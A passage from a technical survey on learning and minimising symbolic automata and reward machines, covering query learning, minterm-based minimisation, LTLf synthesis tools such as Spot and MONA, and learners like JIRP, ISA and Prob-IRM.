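The same paper has a positive result for automata that read numbers and have intervals as guards. The smallest value in each interval is enough to represent it. If readings below 100 lead to one state and all others to a second state, the sample needs only the readings 0 and 100. The learner recovers the guards by extending each observed reading upwards until the next observed reading that leads to a different state. For example, if 0, 100, 400 and 500 lead to one state and 150 and 200 lead to another, the learner gives the second state the interval [150,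 400) and the first state everything else.

Extra readings can confuse the DFA learner that Fisman and colleagues use inside their method, so the method first discards readings that don't seem to mark a boundary. Habermehl and Loulergue (2026), in *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras*, show how this can go wrong. Their example has five sequences:

| Sequence | Label |
|---|---|
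| empty | reject |
| 0 | accept |
| 100 | reject |
| 0, 0 | reject |
| 0, 99 | accept |

The older method discards the reading 99 and learns an automaton that accepts only the sequence 0. That automaton contradicts the last row, so the method falls back on one that accepts only the two positive sequences.

Habermehl and Loulergue propose an algorithm called SAI that avoids this. It starts with guards that are always true, so that only the length of a sequence matters. It then goes through the states in order and merges each one with a finished state if the data allow. If they don't, it keeps the state as a new one, and if that isn't possible either, it splits the guard leading to the state. On the five sequences, it places a boundary at 99 and returns an automaton that also classifies new sequences.

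SAI also needs smaller characteristic samples. For an automaton with 4 states and 10 edges, the formulas in the paper give 46 sequences for SAI and up to 496 for the older method. Neither algorithm handles guards over propositions, which Habermehl and Loulergue leave to future work. They think the most promising approach is to look for conditions on the guards that make efficient identification possible.

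### Learning by asking questions

A learner may do better if it can ask questions. In a membership query, it chooses a sequence and asks for the outcome. In an equivalence query, it proposes a machine, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a sequence for which the machine gives the wrong outcome.

Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns DFAs using both kinds of query. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of states, the number of letters and the length of the longest counterexample. L* treats labels as unrelated letters, so it has to find out where each label leads from each state. This takes about as many queries as a characteristic sample has traces. For the Coffee machine that is roughly 2,000, and the number doubles with each new proposition.

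An agent can approximate an equivalence query by using its current machine until an episode contradicts it. Angluin replaces the i-th query with a check of (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2) / ε random episodes, and the learner accepts its machine if none contradicts it. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 37 episodes for the first query and 100 for the tenth. Membership queries are harder for an agent because it has to produce the chosen labels itself. For example, it can't ask about coffee and a decoration together if no cell contains both.

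Description length also limits the number of equivalence queries. A learner can keep a list of every machine that fits the answers so far and always propose the list's majority vote. Each counterexample then eliminates at least half of the list, so log2(N) queries are enough for N machines. This gives 2,048 queries for four-state tables and about 77 for machines with 5 edges and 9 literals. However, a list of 2^77 machines is far too long to store, and the majority vote may be too complicated to belong to the class.

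Fisman and colleagues argue that guards over propositions are hard to learn even with both kinds of query. They describe a teacher that answers "no" to every query, ruling out only one valuation each time. The learner has to continue until one valuation is left, because the target could be any guard that holds for exactly one of those remaining. Such a guard is a conjunction of k literals, so a learner seems to need 2^k − 1 queries in the worst case to learn a guard of size k. This would be 255 queries for eight propositions and more than a million for 20.

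This argument has a gap, because the learner can start by proposing the guard "false". If the target holds for exactly one valuation, that valuation is the only possible counterexample, so the teacher has to reveal it. The learner then proposes the right guard in its second query. Angluin's original version of the argument prevents this by letting the learner propose only guards that hold for a single valuation. Angluin (1990) points out in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that the difficulty disappears if the learner may propose the empty set.

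If the guard can be any Boolean function, a learner needs at least 2^k queries in the worst case, because a teacher can reveal the answer for just one valuation per query. But most Boolean functions can only be written as very long guards, so this bound doesn't show that short guards are hard to learn.

Conjunctions are easy to learn. The learner starts with the conjunction of all 2k literals, which is always false. The first counterexample must therefore satisfy the target, so the learner deletes the k literals that are false for it. Each later counterexample removes at least one more. With eight propositions, the learner needs at most ten equivalence queries and no membership queries. This is a special case of a method that Angluin gives for formulas with short clauses.

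A version of the same method handles DNF guards with at most j literals in each conjunction, using at most about (2k + 1)^j queries. For j = 2, as in the Coffee machine, the bound is 289 queries with eight propositions, which is no better than checking all 256 valuations. With 20 propositions it is 1,681 queries, compared with about a million valuations. The exponent depends on the length of the longest conjunction, not on the total number of states, edges or literals.

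Angluin proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all DFAs, or all DNF formulas with conjunctions of unlimited length, from equivalence queries alone. This holds whether or not P = NP. A hostile teacher can answer any reasonably short proposal with a counterexample that rules out very few of the remaining candidates. The theorem doesn't extend to random examples, which are closer to what an agent collects.

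### Decision diagrams and the apparent conflict

In 2018, George Argyros and Loris D'Antoni published the algorithm MAT*, which seems to contradict these negative results. As Fisman and colleagues summarise it, MAT* learns symbolic automata efficiently if single guards can be learned efficiently and if joining several guards with "or" does not make them exponentially larger. Decision diagrams meet the first condition.

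MAT* runs a separate guard learner for each possible edge. To answer a learner's query about whether a valuation satisfies the guard on the edge from u to v, MAT* appends the valuation to a sequence that reaches u and uses membership queries to check whether the longer sequence reaches v. Once every learner has proposed a guard, MAT* checks that the guards leaving each state cover every valuation exactly once. Any valuation they miss or cover twice is a counterexample that MAT* finds without help from the teacher. When the teacher rejects the whole machine, MAT* searches for the step where the machine first goes wrong and either corrects a guard there or adds a state.

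Fisman and colleagues attribute the conflict to different measures of size. MAT* is efficient relative to the number of nodes in the diagrams, while they measure size by formulas and the number of propositions. With a bad variable order, the diagram for the guard "both items of some pair" needs exponentially many nodes, so an algorithm can run in time polynomial in the diagram's size but exponential in the number of propositions.

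This explanation covers guards with large diagrams, but not the guards in the 2^k − 1 argument. A conjunction of k literals has a diagram with only k nodes under any variable order, so a diagram learner finds it with polynomially many queries. The two claims contradict each other for these guards, but the contradiction disappears because a learner can propose "false".

The proof based on satisfiability doesn't work for diagrams either. In a reduced diagram, any guard other than "false" has a path that ends in true, and a program can find one in at most k steps. The hard part is building the diagram from a formula, which can take exponential time and space.

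Fisman and colleagues say that decision diagrams also meet the second condition of MAT*, but this can fail when the variable order is fixed. Suppose there are 16 switches, and four more propositions encode a number from 1 to 16. Guard i holds if the number is i and switch i is on. Each guard needs five nodes, and no two guards overlap. Joined by "or", the guards test whether the switch with the given number is on. A diagram that tests the switches first needs a separate path for every combination of their values, which takes 131,069 nodes. One that tests the number first needs 31. MAT* can encounter the large diagram if the 16 guards lead to states that it hasn't yet learned to tell apart, because it then treats the guards as one edge.

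Argyros and D'Antoni tested MAT* with decision diagrams on 1,500 automata, and the number of queries grew about linearly with the number of states. These automata had only four propositions, too few to show exponential growth in k.

Reward machines also produce outputs, which MAT* doesn't handle directly. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (2025) presents a learner for symbolic machines with outputs and proves that it terminates, including when guards are over propositions. The learner will therefore eventually find the machine, but with finitely many valuations, a learner could also do that by trying every label.

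## Experiments with automata tools: minimisation and synthesis

Programs that minimise an automaton look for a smaller one with exactly the same behaviour, where "smaller" nearly always means fewer states. Tables and symbolic automata need the same number of states, so experiments with these programs mostly compare different ways of reaching the same result. They show how much time and memory each way of storing transitions takes. They can't show which machine describes the intended task, because minimisation never turns the lenient Coffee machine into the strict one, or the reverse.

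### Minterms

Classical minimisation algorithms try every letter of the alphabet, so with k propositions they try 2^k labels. Much of this work is repetition. For example, no guard in the Coffee machine uses the proposition mail, so from any given state, {c} and {c, mail} lead to the same successor.

A minterm is a satisfiable conjunction of all the automaton's guards, each either plain or negated. Labels that satisfy the same minterm trigger the same transitions in every state, so a program can treat each minterm as one letter and run any DFA algorithm.

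D'Antoni and Veanes compute minterms with a binary tree whose root stands for all labels. The program takes the guards one at a time and splits every leaf in which some labels satisfy the guard and others don't. For the lenient Coffee machine, this gives 7 minterms in place of 256 labels. The propositions c, o and ∗ have eight combinations, and the guards separate all of them except {c, o} and {c, o, ∗}. A table over minterms therefore needs 14 entries for the two working states instead of 512. The strict machine has 5 minterms, because every label with a broken decoration leads to reject. By this count the strict machine is smaller, although it has one more literal.

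An automaton with m guards over k propositions can have up to 2^m minterms, but never more than 2^k. D'Antoni and Veanes construct automata that reach 2^k with very short guards. We can read their example as a task with deadlines, where proposition a2 must be true on the second step, a3 on the third, and so on up to ak, and missing any deadline means failure. The first step doesn't affect the outcome, but the automaton still records whether a1 was true on it, so it has two parallel chains of states with the same guards. Not counting the failure state, it has 2k states, 2k edges and 2k literals. The propositions can be true in any combination, so every valuation is its own minterm. With 20 propositions, the automaton has 40 states, 40 literals and 1,048,576 minterms.

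### Minimising with guards instead of letters

D'Antoni and Veanes adapt two classical algorithms to symbolic automata and add a new one. All three begin by separating accepting states from the others.

Moore's algorithm marks pairs of states that behave differently. Suppose it has already marked the pair p and q. If one edge leads to p with guard φ, another leads to q with guard ψ, and some label satisfies both guards, it also marks the pair of states those edges come from. It repeats this step until it finds no new pairs, then merges the states in each unmarked pair. It needs no minterms because it only tests whether φ ∧ ψ is satisfiable. But it may compare every edge with every other edge, which for n states can mean about n⁴ tests.

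Hopcroft's algorithm takes one group of states R and one letter at a time, and splits any group in which the letter leads some states into R and others elsewhere. After a split it usually has to process only the smaller part, which keeps the number of steps per letter to about n log n for n states. The symbolic version uses minterms as letters, so it takes exponential time on the automaton with two chains.

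The new algorithm keeps Hopcroft's groups but does not loop over letters. For each state with an edge into R, it joins the guards on all such edges with "or" to form one condition. It first separates these states from those with no edge into R. It then uses satisfiability tests to separate states whose conditions differ on at least one label.

With three propositions, the automaton with two chains shows how this works:

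1. R is the accepting state. Only the last working state of each chain leads there, both with guard a3, so these two states form a group.
2. R is that group. The two states one step earlier lead there, both with guard a2, so they form another group.
3. R is the second group. Only the start state leads there, with the condition a1 ∨ ¬a1, which is always true. This separates the start state from the failure state.

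The algorithm then merges the two chains. It never lists the eight valuations, and a1 disappears from the result.

### Benchmarks

The table gives times from D'Antoni and Veanes on three kinds of automata.

| Automata | Moore | Hopcroft with minterms | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two chains, 11 propositions | under 1 ms | 1 s | under 1 ms |
| Two chains, 31 propositions | 0.1 s | not given | under 1 ms |
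| Password rules, 444 states | over 43 s | 90 ms | 15 ms |
| Regular expressions, whole set | not given | 20 s | 0.8 s |

The password automaton combines four rules: 40 visible characters, at least two letters, at least one digit, and at least one character that is not a letter, digit or underscore. Moore's algorithm is by far the slowest here because the automaton has many states. With two chains, there are few states but many minterms, and Hopcroft's algorithm is the slowest.

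The regular expressions are search patterns from a public website, over an alphabet of the 65,536 characters of 16-bit Unicode. The paper gives the size of the set as both 1,850 and 1,700 automata, with an average of 100 states and a maximum of 15,800. Minimisation removed 32% of the states. The number of minterms never grew exponentially on this set, and was two to three times smaller than the number of guards. One typical pattern gave an automaton with 47 states, 16 guards and 7 minterms, which minimisation reduced to 23 states. A table for the 47 states would need about 3 million entries over all characters, compared with 329 over minterms.

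Regular expressions have few minterms because their guards are mostly sets such as "digit" and "letter or digit", which either contain one another or don't overlap. The number of minterms is less predictable when guards are built from propositions. A reward machine with a separate one-literal guard for each of OfficeWorld's eight propositions would have 256 minterms, as many as the table has columns. This holds even in the grid where the agent can produce only nine labels, because minterms depend on which guards can logically hold together, whether or not the environment allows the combination.

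Storing guards as ranges of characters doesn't avoid the problem. D'Antoni and Veanes also ran a Java library that does this, and it was slow on the two chains even with Moore's algorithm. If labels are binary numbers with one digit per proposition, a guard that requires the last digit to be 1 covers every odd number, and each needs its own range.

On 5 million random DFAs with 5 to 1,000 states and 2 to 50 letters, the new algorithm was never slower than the other two. In a second set of 220 automata, each letter was a pair of a string and an integer. The new algorithm minimised automata with up to 96 states from this set in under 1.5 seconds, while both older algorithms were impractical with a time limit of 20 seconds.

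### Minimisation that can stop early

These algorithms start with large groups of states and split them, so if they are stopped halfway, some groups may still contain states that behave differently. The algorithm in Homburg and Duggirala's *Incremental Minimization of Symbolic Automata* instead merges only states that it has proved equivalent, so a user can stop it at any time and still have a correct automaton.

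To compare two states, the algorithm picks a label, follows it from both, and compares the successors in the same way. It then crosses off every label that satisfies the same two guards, so it doesn't have to try them one by one. It skips any two states whose shortest routes to acceptance differ in length. In the Coffee machine, only u0 and u1 are equally far from acceptance, at one step each, and the label {o} distinguishes them.

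Homburg and Duggirala tested the algorithm on nearly 2,000 automata from regular expressions, all with fewer than 400 states. It was generally faster than their minterm-based version of Moore's algorithm on automata with fewer than about 150 states. The new algorithm of D'Antoni and Veanes was almost always faster still. The exceptions were automata with few states to merge, such as one that minimisation reduced only from 129 states to 122.

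The incremental method has the advantage of making quick progress on large automata. For most automata with more than 200 states, it achieved 80% of the reduction in less than 20% of its total running time. A version that computed all minterms first took about as long to finish on large automata, but had reduced them less when stopped early.

### Explicit states and decision-diagram transitions

Many tools build automata from formulas in temporal logic, which describes how a sequence of steps should unfold. Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) has operators such as F, which means "at this step or some later one". The formula F(c ∧ F o) requires coffee at some step and the office at that step or later, so both can happen at once, as in the lenient Coffee machine.

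The smallest DFA for an LTLf formula can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool*, point out that this happens only in the worst case, whereas the alphabet is always exponential in the number of propositions. Storing transitions compactly therefore helps a tool on every formula.

MONA, a tool first described in 1995, uses decision diagrams. *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (2017) explains that MONA returns a single shared MTBDD with one root for each state.

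*On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis* (Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues, 2021) calls an automaton semi-symbolic when its states are explicit and only its transitions are symbolic. In a fully symbolic automaton, binary variables encode the state as well. Two variables are enough for the four states of the Coffee machine, and seven for 100 states.

### Why a theoretically smaller automaton did not help

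Zhu and colleagues used semi-symbolic automata to compare two ways of reaching the smallest DFA. MONA, which represents Hopcroft's approach, builds automata for small parts of a formula, combines them and minimises after each step. Brzozowski's approach reverses an automaton, makes it deterministic and removes unreachable states. Repeating these steps once produces the minimal automaton.

Brzozowski's approach looks promising because the automaton for the reversed sequences is at most exponential in the length of the formula, rather than doubly exponential. Zhu and colleagues used MONA to build this automaton and then tried two versions of the second round. The explicit version used the automata library Spot to construct the states one by one. The symbolic version gave each state of the reversed automaton its own binary variable and did not construct the states of the final automaton.

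The experiments measured complete runs of reactive synthesis, in which a program has to find a controller that satisfies a formula whatever inputs the controller receives. The benchmarks were 1,000 random formulas and three families of two-player games, with limits of 1,000 seconds and 8 GB of memory. Hopcroft's approach solved many more cases than either version of Brzozowski's. On the random formulas, the symbolic version had solved more cases than the explicit one after 10 seconds but fewer after 1,000. More time would not have helped, because the unsolved cases had run out of memory. The symbolic version solved none of the games based on counters.

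The sizes of the automata explain this result. On many random formulas, the reversed automaton had about as many states as the ordinary one, and on most of the games it had more. If both have 100 states, the symbolic version of Brzozowski's approach uses 100 binary variables, while a fully symbolic encoding of the ordinary automaton uses seven. The bounds were correct, but the benchmark formulas rarely came close to the worst case. This is a reason to be cautious about choosing a form for reward machines from worst-case theorems alone.

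### MTBDD-based automata in Spot

Recent versions of Spot also use MTBDDs. In the 2025 paper, Duret-Lutz and colleagues translate LTLf into MTBDDs without going through MONA. Each state is a formula describing what remains to be satisfied, and its diagram gives the remaining formula after each possible label. They report that their tools compare favourably with others on benchmarks from the LTLf synthesis competition.

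Their running example has five propositions. The output o1 must copy the input i1 whenever i0 is true, and copy i2 whenever i0 is false. A second output, o2, must be true on the last step exactly if i0 was true at some point. After merging equivalent states, the automaton has two working states and a failure state. We can count the transitions of the two working states in several ways:

| Form | Size |
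|---|---|
| Explicit table | 64 entries |
| Shared MTBDD | 11 inner nodes |
| One edge for each path through the MTBDD | 24 edges, 88 literals |

The diagram is small because the two states share most of their tests. Writing the edges separately repeats these tests and produces more literals than table entries. The node count also depends on the variable order, which the tool's synthesis method restricts. If a controller sees the current inputs before it acts, its diagram must test all inputs before any outputs.

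*Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to some formulas about infinite sequences, in Spot 2.15. To minimise states without using minterms, the method replaces each successor in a diagram with the number of its group. Two states stay together only if their diagrams are then identical, which is easy to check because a reduced diagram is unique for a given order. In the Coffee machine, u0 and u1 start in the same group, but the first round separates them because their diagrams lead to accept under different conditions. Duret-Lutz and colleagues describe the method as a variant of Moore's algorithm similar to the one in MONA, whereas Zhu and colleagues class MONA under Hopcroft.

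The 2026 experiments used 494 formulas: 310 from patterns that can be made longer, 76 from earlier papers and 108 from a synthesis competition. Spot had to convert each MTBDD back into a list of edges for output, which is slow because the conversion goes through every path. Even so, the new translation was often at least ten times as fast as the old one on the scalable patterns. Minimising the states added almost no time. On the 108 competition formulas, Spot could also search for a controller directly on the MTBDDs, which was faster still because it skipped the conversion.

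The old translation was faster on two families of formulas whose smallest automata grow doubly exponentially. In one case, the new method built 7,559 states and the old one built 6,454, and both then reduced them to 6,207. Compact transitions don't help much when there are so many states.

Other recent tools build on Spot's translation. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) extends it to controllers that cannot see all the inputs. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) uses it to find controllers that satisfy as much as possible in 1,145 competition problems that have no perfect solution. Spot reached the 300-second limit while building the automata for only 30 of these problems (under 3%).

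### Edges and transitions as separate counts

Spot can also minimise automata with a satisfiability solver, and its log has separate columns for states, edges and transitions. The transition count is the number of valuations covered by the guards, which corresponds to the number of table entries. Spot's *SAT-based minimization of deterministic ω-automata* shows this for an automaton with six states and three propositions, a, b and c. The automaton accepts an infinite sequence if c is eventually always true and either b is true at least once or a is eventually always true.

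The search returned different four-state automata for this condition under two settings, and no three-state automaton of the requested type exists. The literal counts below come from the guards as Spot prints them.

| Search | States | Transitions | Edges | Literals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one state at a time | 4 | 32 | 11 | 27 |
| Incremental search with assumptions | 4 | 32 | 12 | 36 |

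Both automata are complete, so each must have 4 × 8 = 32 transitions.

The extra edge comes from a choice that does not affect what the automaton accepts. Once b has occurred, the automaton only has to check that c is eventually always true, and one state records that c has just been false. If c is false again on the next step, the automaton can stay in that state or leave it. The first automaton always leaves, using one edge with no literals. The second stays if b is the only true proposition and leaves otherwise, which takes two edges and six literals. The solver was minimising states, so its objective did not favour the simpler version.

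The smallest complete automata for a behaviour on finite traces cannot differ in this way, but those for a behaviour on infinite sequences sometimes can. Learned reward machines can differ similarly, but because the traces leave many table entries unused.

The solver's input also grows with the alphabet. According to Spot, the number of clauses is proportional to the number of labels, so each new proposition roughly doubles it. One search on the six-state example, which has only three propositions, produced 173,183 clauses. Storing the finished automaton with short guards does not reduce the number of clauses, because the encoding still treats every label separately.

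## What published reward machine learners minimise, and what they found

Most published reward machine learners look for a machine with the fewest states. Some then break ties by guard length, and one adds guard length and errors into a single score. Users also set limits, such as the number of edges allowed between two states, and these limits can matter as much as the objective.

### Fewest states over whole labels

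JIRP, the joint inference algorithm of Xu and colleagues, treats each label as a single letter, so the machines it learns are tables. It trains an agent with its current hypothesis and stores every episode in which the hypothesis gives the wrong rewards. It then searches for the machine with the fewest states that reproduces the rewards in all the stored episodes, without counting edges or guards.

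The exact version of this search uses a satisfiability (SAT) solver, much like the DFA encoding of Heule and Verwer. It tries n = 1, 2, … states and returns the first machine the solver finds, even if other machines with the same number of states would also qualify.

Minimising states also lets Xu and colleagues prove that JIRP converges. Each stored episode contradicts the hypothesis current at the time, so JIRP never returns to a rejected hypothesis. The minimum number of states never falls, because JIRP keeps every stored episode, and it never exceeds the number in the true machine, because the true machine fits every episode. If there are finitely many possible rewards, only finitely many machines are that small, so JIRP must eventually settle on one.

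This argument would work for any measure that allows only finitely many machines of each size, such as the number of edges plus the number of literals. The number of literals alone does not qualify, because a chain of unconditional edges can have any length and contain no literals.

The proof also requires episodes long enough for the agent to produce a trace that exposes any remaining error. A length of 2^(M+1) × (A + 1) − 1 steps is sufficient, where M is the number of environment states and A the number of machine states. For the 108 cells of OfficeWorld and a four-state machine, that is about 3 × 10^33 steps, whereas the OfficeWorld experiments used episodes of 1,000 steps.

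Those experiments used a state-merging method called RPNI instead of the SAT solver, because Xu and colleagues found that the solver does not scale to large problems. RPNI builds a tree with one branch for each recorded trace and merges states as long as the result still fits the traces. It then sends every missing transition to a sink state with a fixed output. This takes polynomial time, but the result may have more states than necessary, and the convergence proof no longer applies.

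The agents still reached optimal behaviour within 100,000 training steps on a driving task with three propositions, 150,000 on four office tasks and 400,000 on four tasks in a Minecraft-like grid. On the driving task, one learned machine differed from the designer's but gave the same rewards on every label sequence the vehicle could produce. Xu and colleagues report training steps, not the time spent inferring machines, so the results don't show how long exact minimisation would have taken or whether it would have helped.

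Ties between tables can slow down training. When JIRP adopts a new machine, it can copy an old state's value estimates to a new state if both give the same rewards on every label sequence, including sequences that never occur. Two states can therefore fail this test because of one table entry that the agent will never use, and the agent then has to relearn the new state's values.

Other researchers have reused the approach. According to Parac and colleagues, Corazza and colleagues (2022) applied SAT solving to machines with random rewards, and Verginis and colleagues (2024) adapted JIRP to unreliable labels by converting each probability to true or false. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) keeps the loop over n but replaces the table with guards over the environment's coordinates.

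### Guards written as logic programs

The ISA algorithm of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues learns guards directly. The guard on each edge is a conjunction, and the user sets κ, the maximum number of parallel edges from one state to another.

ISA minimises the number of states first, then the length of the logical rules that describe the machine. An outer loop fixes the number of states and adds one whenever no machine of that size fits the traces. For each number of states, a program called ILASP searches for the shortest set of rules that describes a fitting machine.

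The rules describe when an edge is blocked. For the edge from u0 to u1 with guard c ∧ ¬o, one fact states that the edge exists, one rule blocks it when c is false, and another blocks it when o is true. The machine follows the edge when neither rule applies.

This makes ILASP's search much smaller. With eight propositions, each possible edge needs one fact and 16 blocking rules, whereas it would need 3^8 = 6,561 rules if every complete guard were a separate rule. A limit on guard length would shorten that list, but Furelos-Blanco and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance how many literals the guards will need to keep the machine deterministic.

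A four-state machine with κ = 1 has six possible edges, because the accept and reject states have no outgoing edges. ILASP therefore chooses from 102 facts and rules. A ninth proposition adds only 12 more, but would double the size of a table. Adding a fifth state or raising κ to 2 doubles the total to 204.

Many selections from this list describe the same machine. With κ = 2, each of the Coffee machine's five edges can be numbered 1 or 2, which gives 32 versions. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues remove such copies by numbering states and edges in the order a breadth-first search reaches them. This speeds up the search for a machine.

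### The rule length of a small machine

Parac and colleagues assign lengths to rules in two different ways. In a worked example, they give a rule with one condition length 2, counting one for the conclusion and one for the condition. By that count, a fact that an edge exists has length 1, and a blocking rule has length 3 because it also contains a condition that the time step exists. In an experiment on simplicity, however, they set the length of an edge fact to 2 and the length of a blocking rule to 1.

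The table shows both versions for the two Coffee machines and the two machines that fit the seven traces with the light and the radio.

| Machine | Edges | Literals | Length, counting every atom | Length, edge 2 and literal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient Coffee | 5 | 9 | 32 | 19 |
| Strict Coffee | 5 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Exactly one of light and radio | 2 | 4 | 14 | 8 |
| Coffee, then office | 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

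The first logic program Furelos-Blanco and colleagues give for the Coffee machine has eight blocking rules, because it omits the one for ∗ on the edge from u1 to reject. Their later listing has all nine literals.

Both versions rank these machines in the same order, but they can disagree on others. Suppose the agent succeeds when it has coffee and mail at the office. It has had two successful episodes, each with a single label: {coffee, mail, office, light} in one and {coffee, mail, office, radio} in the other. It has also recorded the incomplete traces {coffee, mail}, {coffee, office} and {mail, office}.

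A machine with one edge, guarded by coffee ∧ mail ∧ office, fits these traces, and so does a machine with two edges, guarded by "light" and "radio". Both machines have two states. If we count every atom, the one-edge machine has length 10 and the two-edge machine has length 8, so the learner returns the two-edge machine. If an edge counts as 2 and a literal as 1, the lengths are 5 and 6, and the learner returns the one-edge machine, which is the intended one. The program, the traces and the number of states are the same in both cases.

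### When the edge limit is too small

ISA's result has the fewest states only for the chosen κ, the cap on parallel edges. Such a cap can force a machine to use extra states, as the Myhill-Nerode argument showed.

A low κ can also rule out every machine. Suppose an episode ends in success as soon as the agent reaches A or B, and the agent also crosses unmarked cells. ISA's automata have only one accepting state, so with κ = 1 a single conjunction must hold for {A} and {B} but not for {}, which is impossible. Extra states don't help, because the machine must accept as soon as it reads {A} or {B}, so the outer loop would keep adding states indefinitely.

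With κ = 2, the problem disappears and two states are enough. When a search times out, a user can't easily tell whether the task needs more states, more edges between states or just more computation.

### One score for rules and errors

ISA requires a machine to fit every trace, which works badly if some labels are wrong. Prob-IRM, by Parac and colleagues, lets ILASP leave traces unexplained but gives each trace a penalty. ILASP then minimises the total rule length plus the penalties of all unexplained traces.

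The labels in this setting are probabilities, such as a 65% chance that the agent is at a coffee machine. Prob-IRM samples ten ordinary traces from each uncertain trace and gives a larger penalty to those that come up more often. Goal, dead-end and incomplete traces have about the same total weight, however many there are of each.

Parac and colleagues allow Prob-IRM up to 10 states from the start and set κ to 1, instead of using an outer loop over the number of states. Such a loop moves on only when no machine fits, but in Prob-IRM even an empty machine is a solution if it incurs enough penalties, so the loop would stop too early. The score doesn't count states, but each extra state needs at least one edge, which adds 2 to the rule length under their weights.

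Suppose κ is 2 and both learners use the seven traces with the light and the radio exactly as recorded. ISA returns the two-state machine about the light and the radio, while Prob-IRM returns "coffee, then office", which scores 6 against the other machine's 8.

The learner wouldn't ignore any of these traces to use fewer rules. The default penalty budget of 3,200 is split equally between two groups, the goal traces and the incomplete traces, so each goal trace carries a penalty of 800 and each incomplete trace 320.

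However, Prob-IRM normally deletes empty labels before learning, and the trivial machine that accepts after any two labels then fits the traces again. It scores only 4, so Prob-IRM would return it. Changing how the traces are prepared can affect the result as much as changing the measure.

### What happened when errors became cheaper

Parac and colleagues tested different penalty budgets on CoffeeMail, where the agent collects coffee and mail in either order and takes both to the office. With budgets of 100 and 200, the learned machines were too simple to solve the task reliably. Larger budgets improved average results but increased variation between runs. They chose 3,200, which they describe as the smallest budget at which ILASP consistently finished within its 60-minute limit.

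Rule lengths help explain the failures. A machine for this task needs six states, including accept and reject. If we ignore cells that contain both coffee and mail, it has nine edges and 15 literals, for a rule length of 33. A machine that only recognises broken decorations has one edge and one literal, for a rule length of 3.

With a budget of 100, each of the three kinds of trace accounts for about 33 points. The full machine's length adds 30 points more than that of the machine that recognises only decorations, and explaining every goal trace saves at most 33. If sensor errors leave more than a tenth of the goal traces unexplained, the full machine scores worse than the smaller one. With a budget of 3,200, the goal traces account for about 1,070 points, so the 30 extra points matter much less.

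Finite penalties can also make the learner switch back and forth. Parac and colleagues describe a task where the agent must reach either A or B, with an edge cost of 6 and a total budget of 10:

1. The agent reaches A, and ILASP learns a machine that accepts only A.
2. The agent reaches B. Each trace now has a penalty of 5, so ignoring B is cheaper than adding an edge.
3. The agent reaches B more often than A. The penalties become about 3 and 7, and ILASP switches to a machine that accepts only B.
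4. The agent reaches A more often again, and ILASP switches back.

The paper's rules seem to allow a smaller solution, a single unconditional edge that accepts both A and B. The example therefore needs at least one more trace to rule out that edge.

Parac and colleagues think endless switching is unlikely in practice because each switch takes more evidence than the last. In their calculation, the tenth machine requires seven new traces and the hundredth requires about 500 million. Prob-IRM also keeps its current machine unless a new one has a strictly better score.

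### Results with noisy labels

Parac and colleagues ran six tasks, three in OfficeWorld, which has eight propositions, and three in WaterWorld, which has six. In the main experiments, the sensor for the first proposition the task requires was 100%, 90% or 80% accurate. For CoffeeMail, this applied to both the coffee and mail sensors.

Prob-IRM usually performed about as well as an agent with a correct handwritten machine. ISA solved the OfficeWorld tasks when labels were perfect but did much worse when they were noisy. We would expect this from a learner that must explain every trace, including those with false labels.

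ISA also failed on one task without noise, which required touching red, green, blue and cyan balls in order, although Furelos-Blanco and colleagues had solved it before. Parac and colleagues attribute the failure to their training setup, which collected many contradicting traces before learning again, so ILASP had to explain all of them at once and ran out of time.

The number of states is a poor guide to how long learning takes. CoffeeMail and VisitABCD, where the agent visits four locations in order, both need six states, counting accept and reject. With 80% accurate sensors, ILASP took an average of 0.3% of the total training time on CoffeeMail and 27% on VisitABCD, with a maximum of 75%. With perfect sensors, it took less than 1% on either task. Parac and colleagues explain that harder tasks and noisier labels produce more examples, and that ILASP has to raise its score limit more often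 before it finds a solution.

Longer sequences were also harder because the chance of recording a successful episode without a false label falls exponentially with the length of the task. With 80% accurate sensors, agents learned to visit up to three locations in order, did worse with four and mostly failed with five.

The weight given to each literal also determines how much detail a machine contains. Parac and colleagues show a VisitABCD machine that handles cells where A and B, or C and D, occur together. Leaving out failures, it has 6 edges and 10 literals, for a length of 22. A machine that assumes one location at a time has 4 edges and 4 literals, for a length of 12. Prob-IRM should include the extra detail only if it explains traces worth more than the 10-point difference in length.

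### Guards over coordinates

Krug and Neider do without propositions. Their guards read the environment's state directly, for example "x is at least 2 and less than 3". The designer doesn't have to write a labelling function, and there is no table of 2^k valuations. (Zhou and Li had already used the name "symbolic reward machine" for a different kind of machine, in which guards can refer to the whole episode so far and the user supplies the structure.)

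In the simpler version, the user provides a list of possible guards. A solver then looks for a consistent machine with one state, then two, and so on. In the more general version, the solver also chooses the numbers in the guards, starting from templates. The templates in the experiments are boxes, which set a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. A guard can also require the agent to be outside a box.

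The user fixes f, the number of templates available in each state, and the result has the fewest states for that f. Krug and Neider mention increasing f and the number of states together, but they chose a fixed f because it is faster.

Unlike κ, f limits all edges leaving a state, including self-loops. Every recorded step needs a guard, so a state that waits for the agent to reach one place needs two templates, one for inside a box and one for outside it. Two templates are therefore enough for each stage of a task like "go to E, then F, then back to A".

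Three templates are generally not enough for a state that must react differently to two separate cells and wait everywhere else. Each cell needs its own template, so the third would have to hold everywhere except in those two cells. A single box or its outside can't do that unless the cells are next to each other. Adding states doesn't help, because the machine has to make all three distinctions after the same history.

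The Coffee task would need many more templates, because one state has to react to two coffee machines and six decorations. Krug and Neider test their learner on two Office World tasks, which have only one place to reach at each stage.

The objective does not penalise the size of a guard, and the method for keeping machines deterministic makes guards long. Each guard requires its own template to hold and all the others to fail. With two coordinates, a box takes four inequalities, so each guard in a state with f templates has 4f inequalities. A state with five templates has up to 100 inequalities in its guards.

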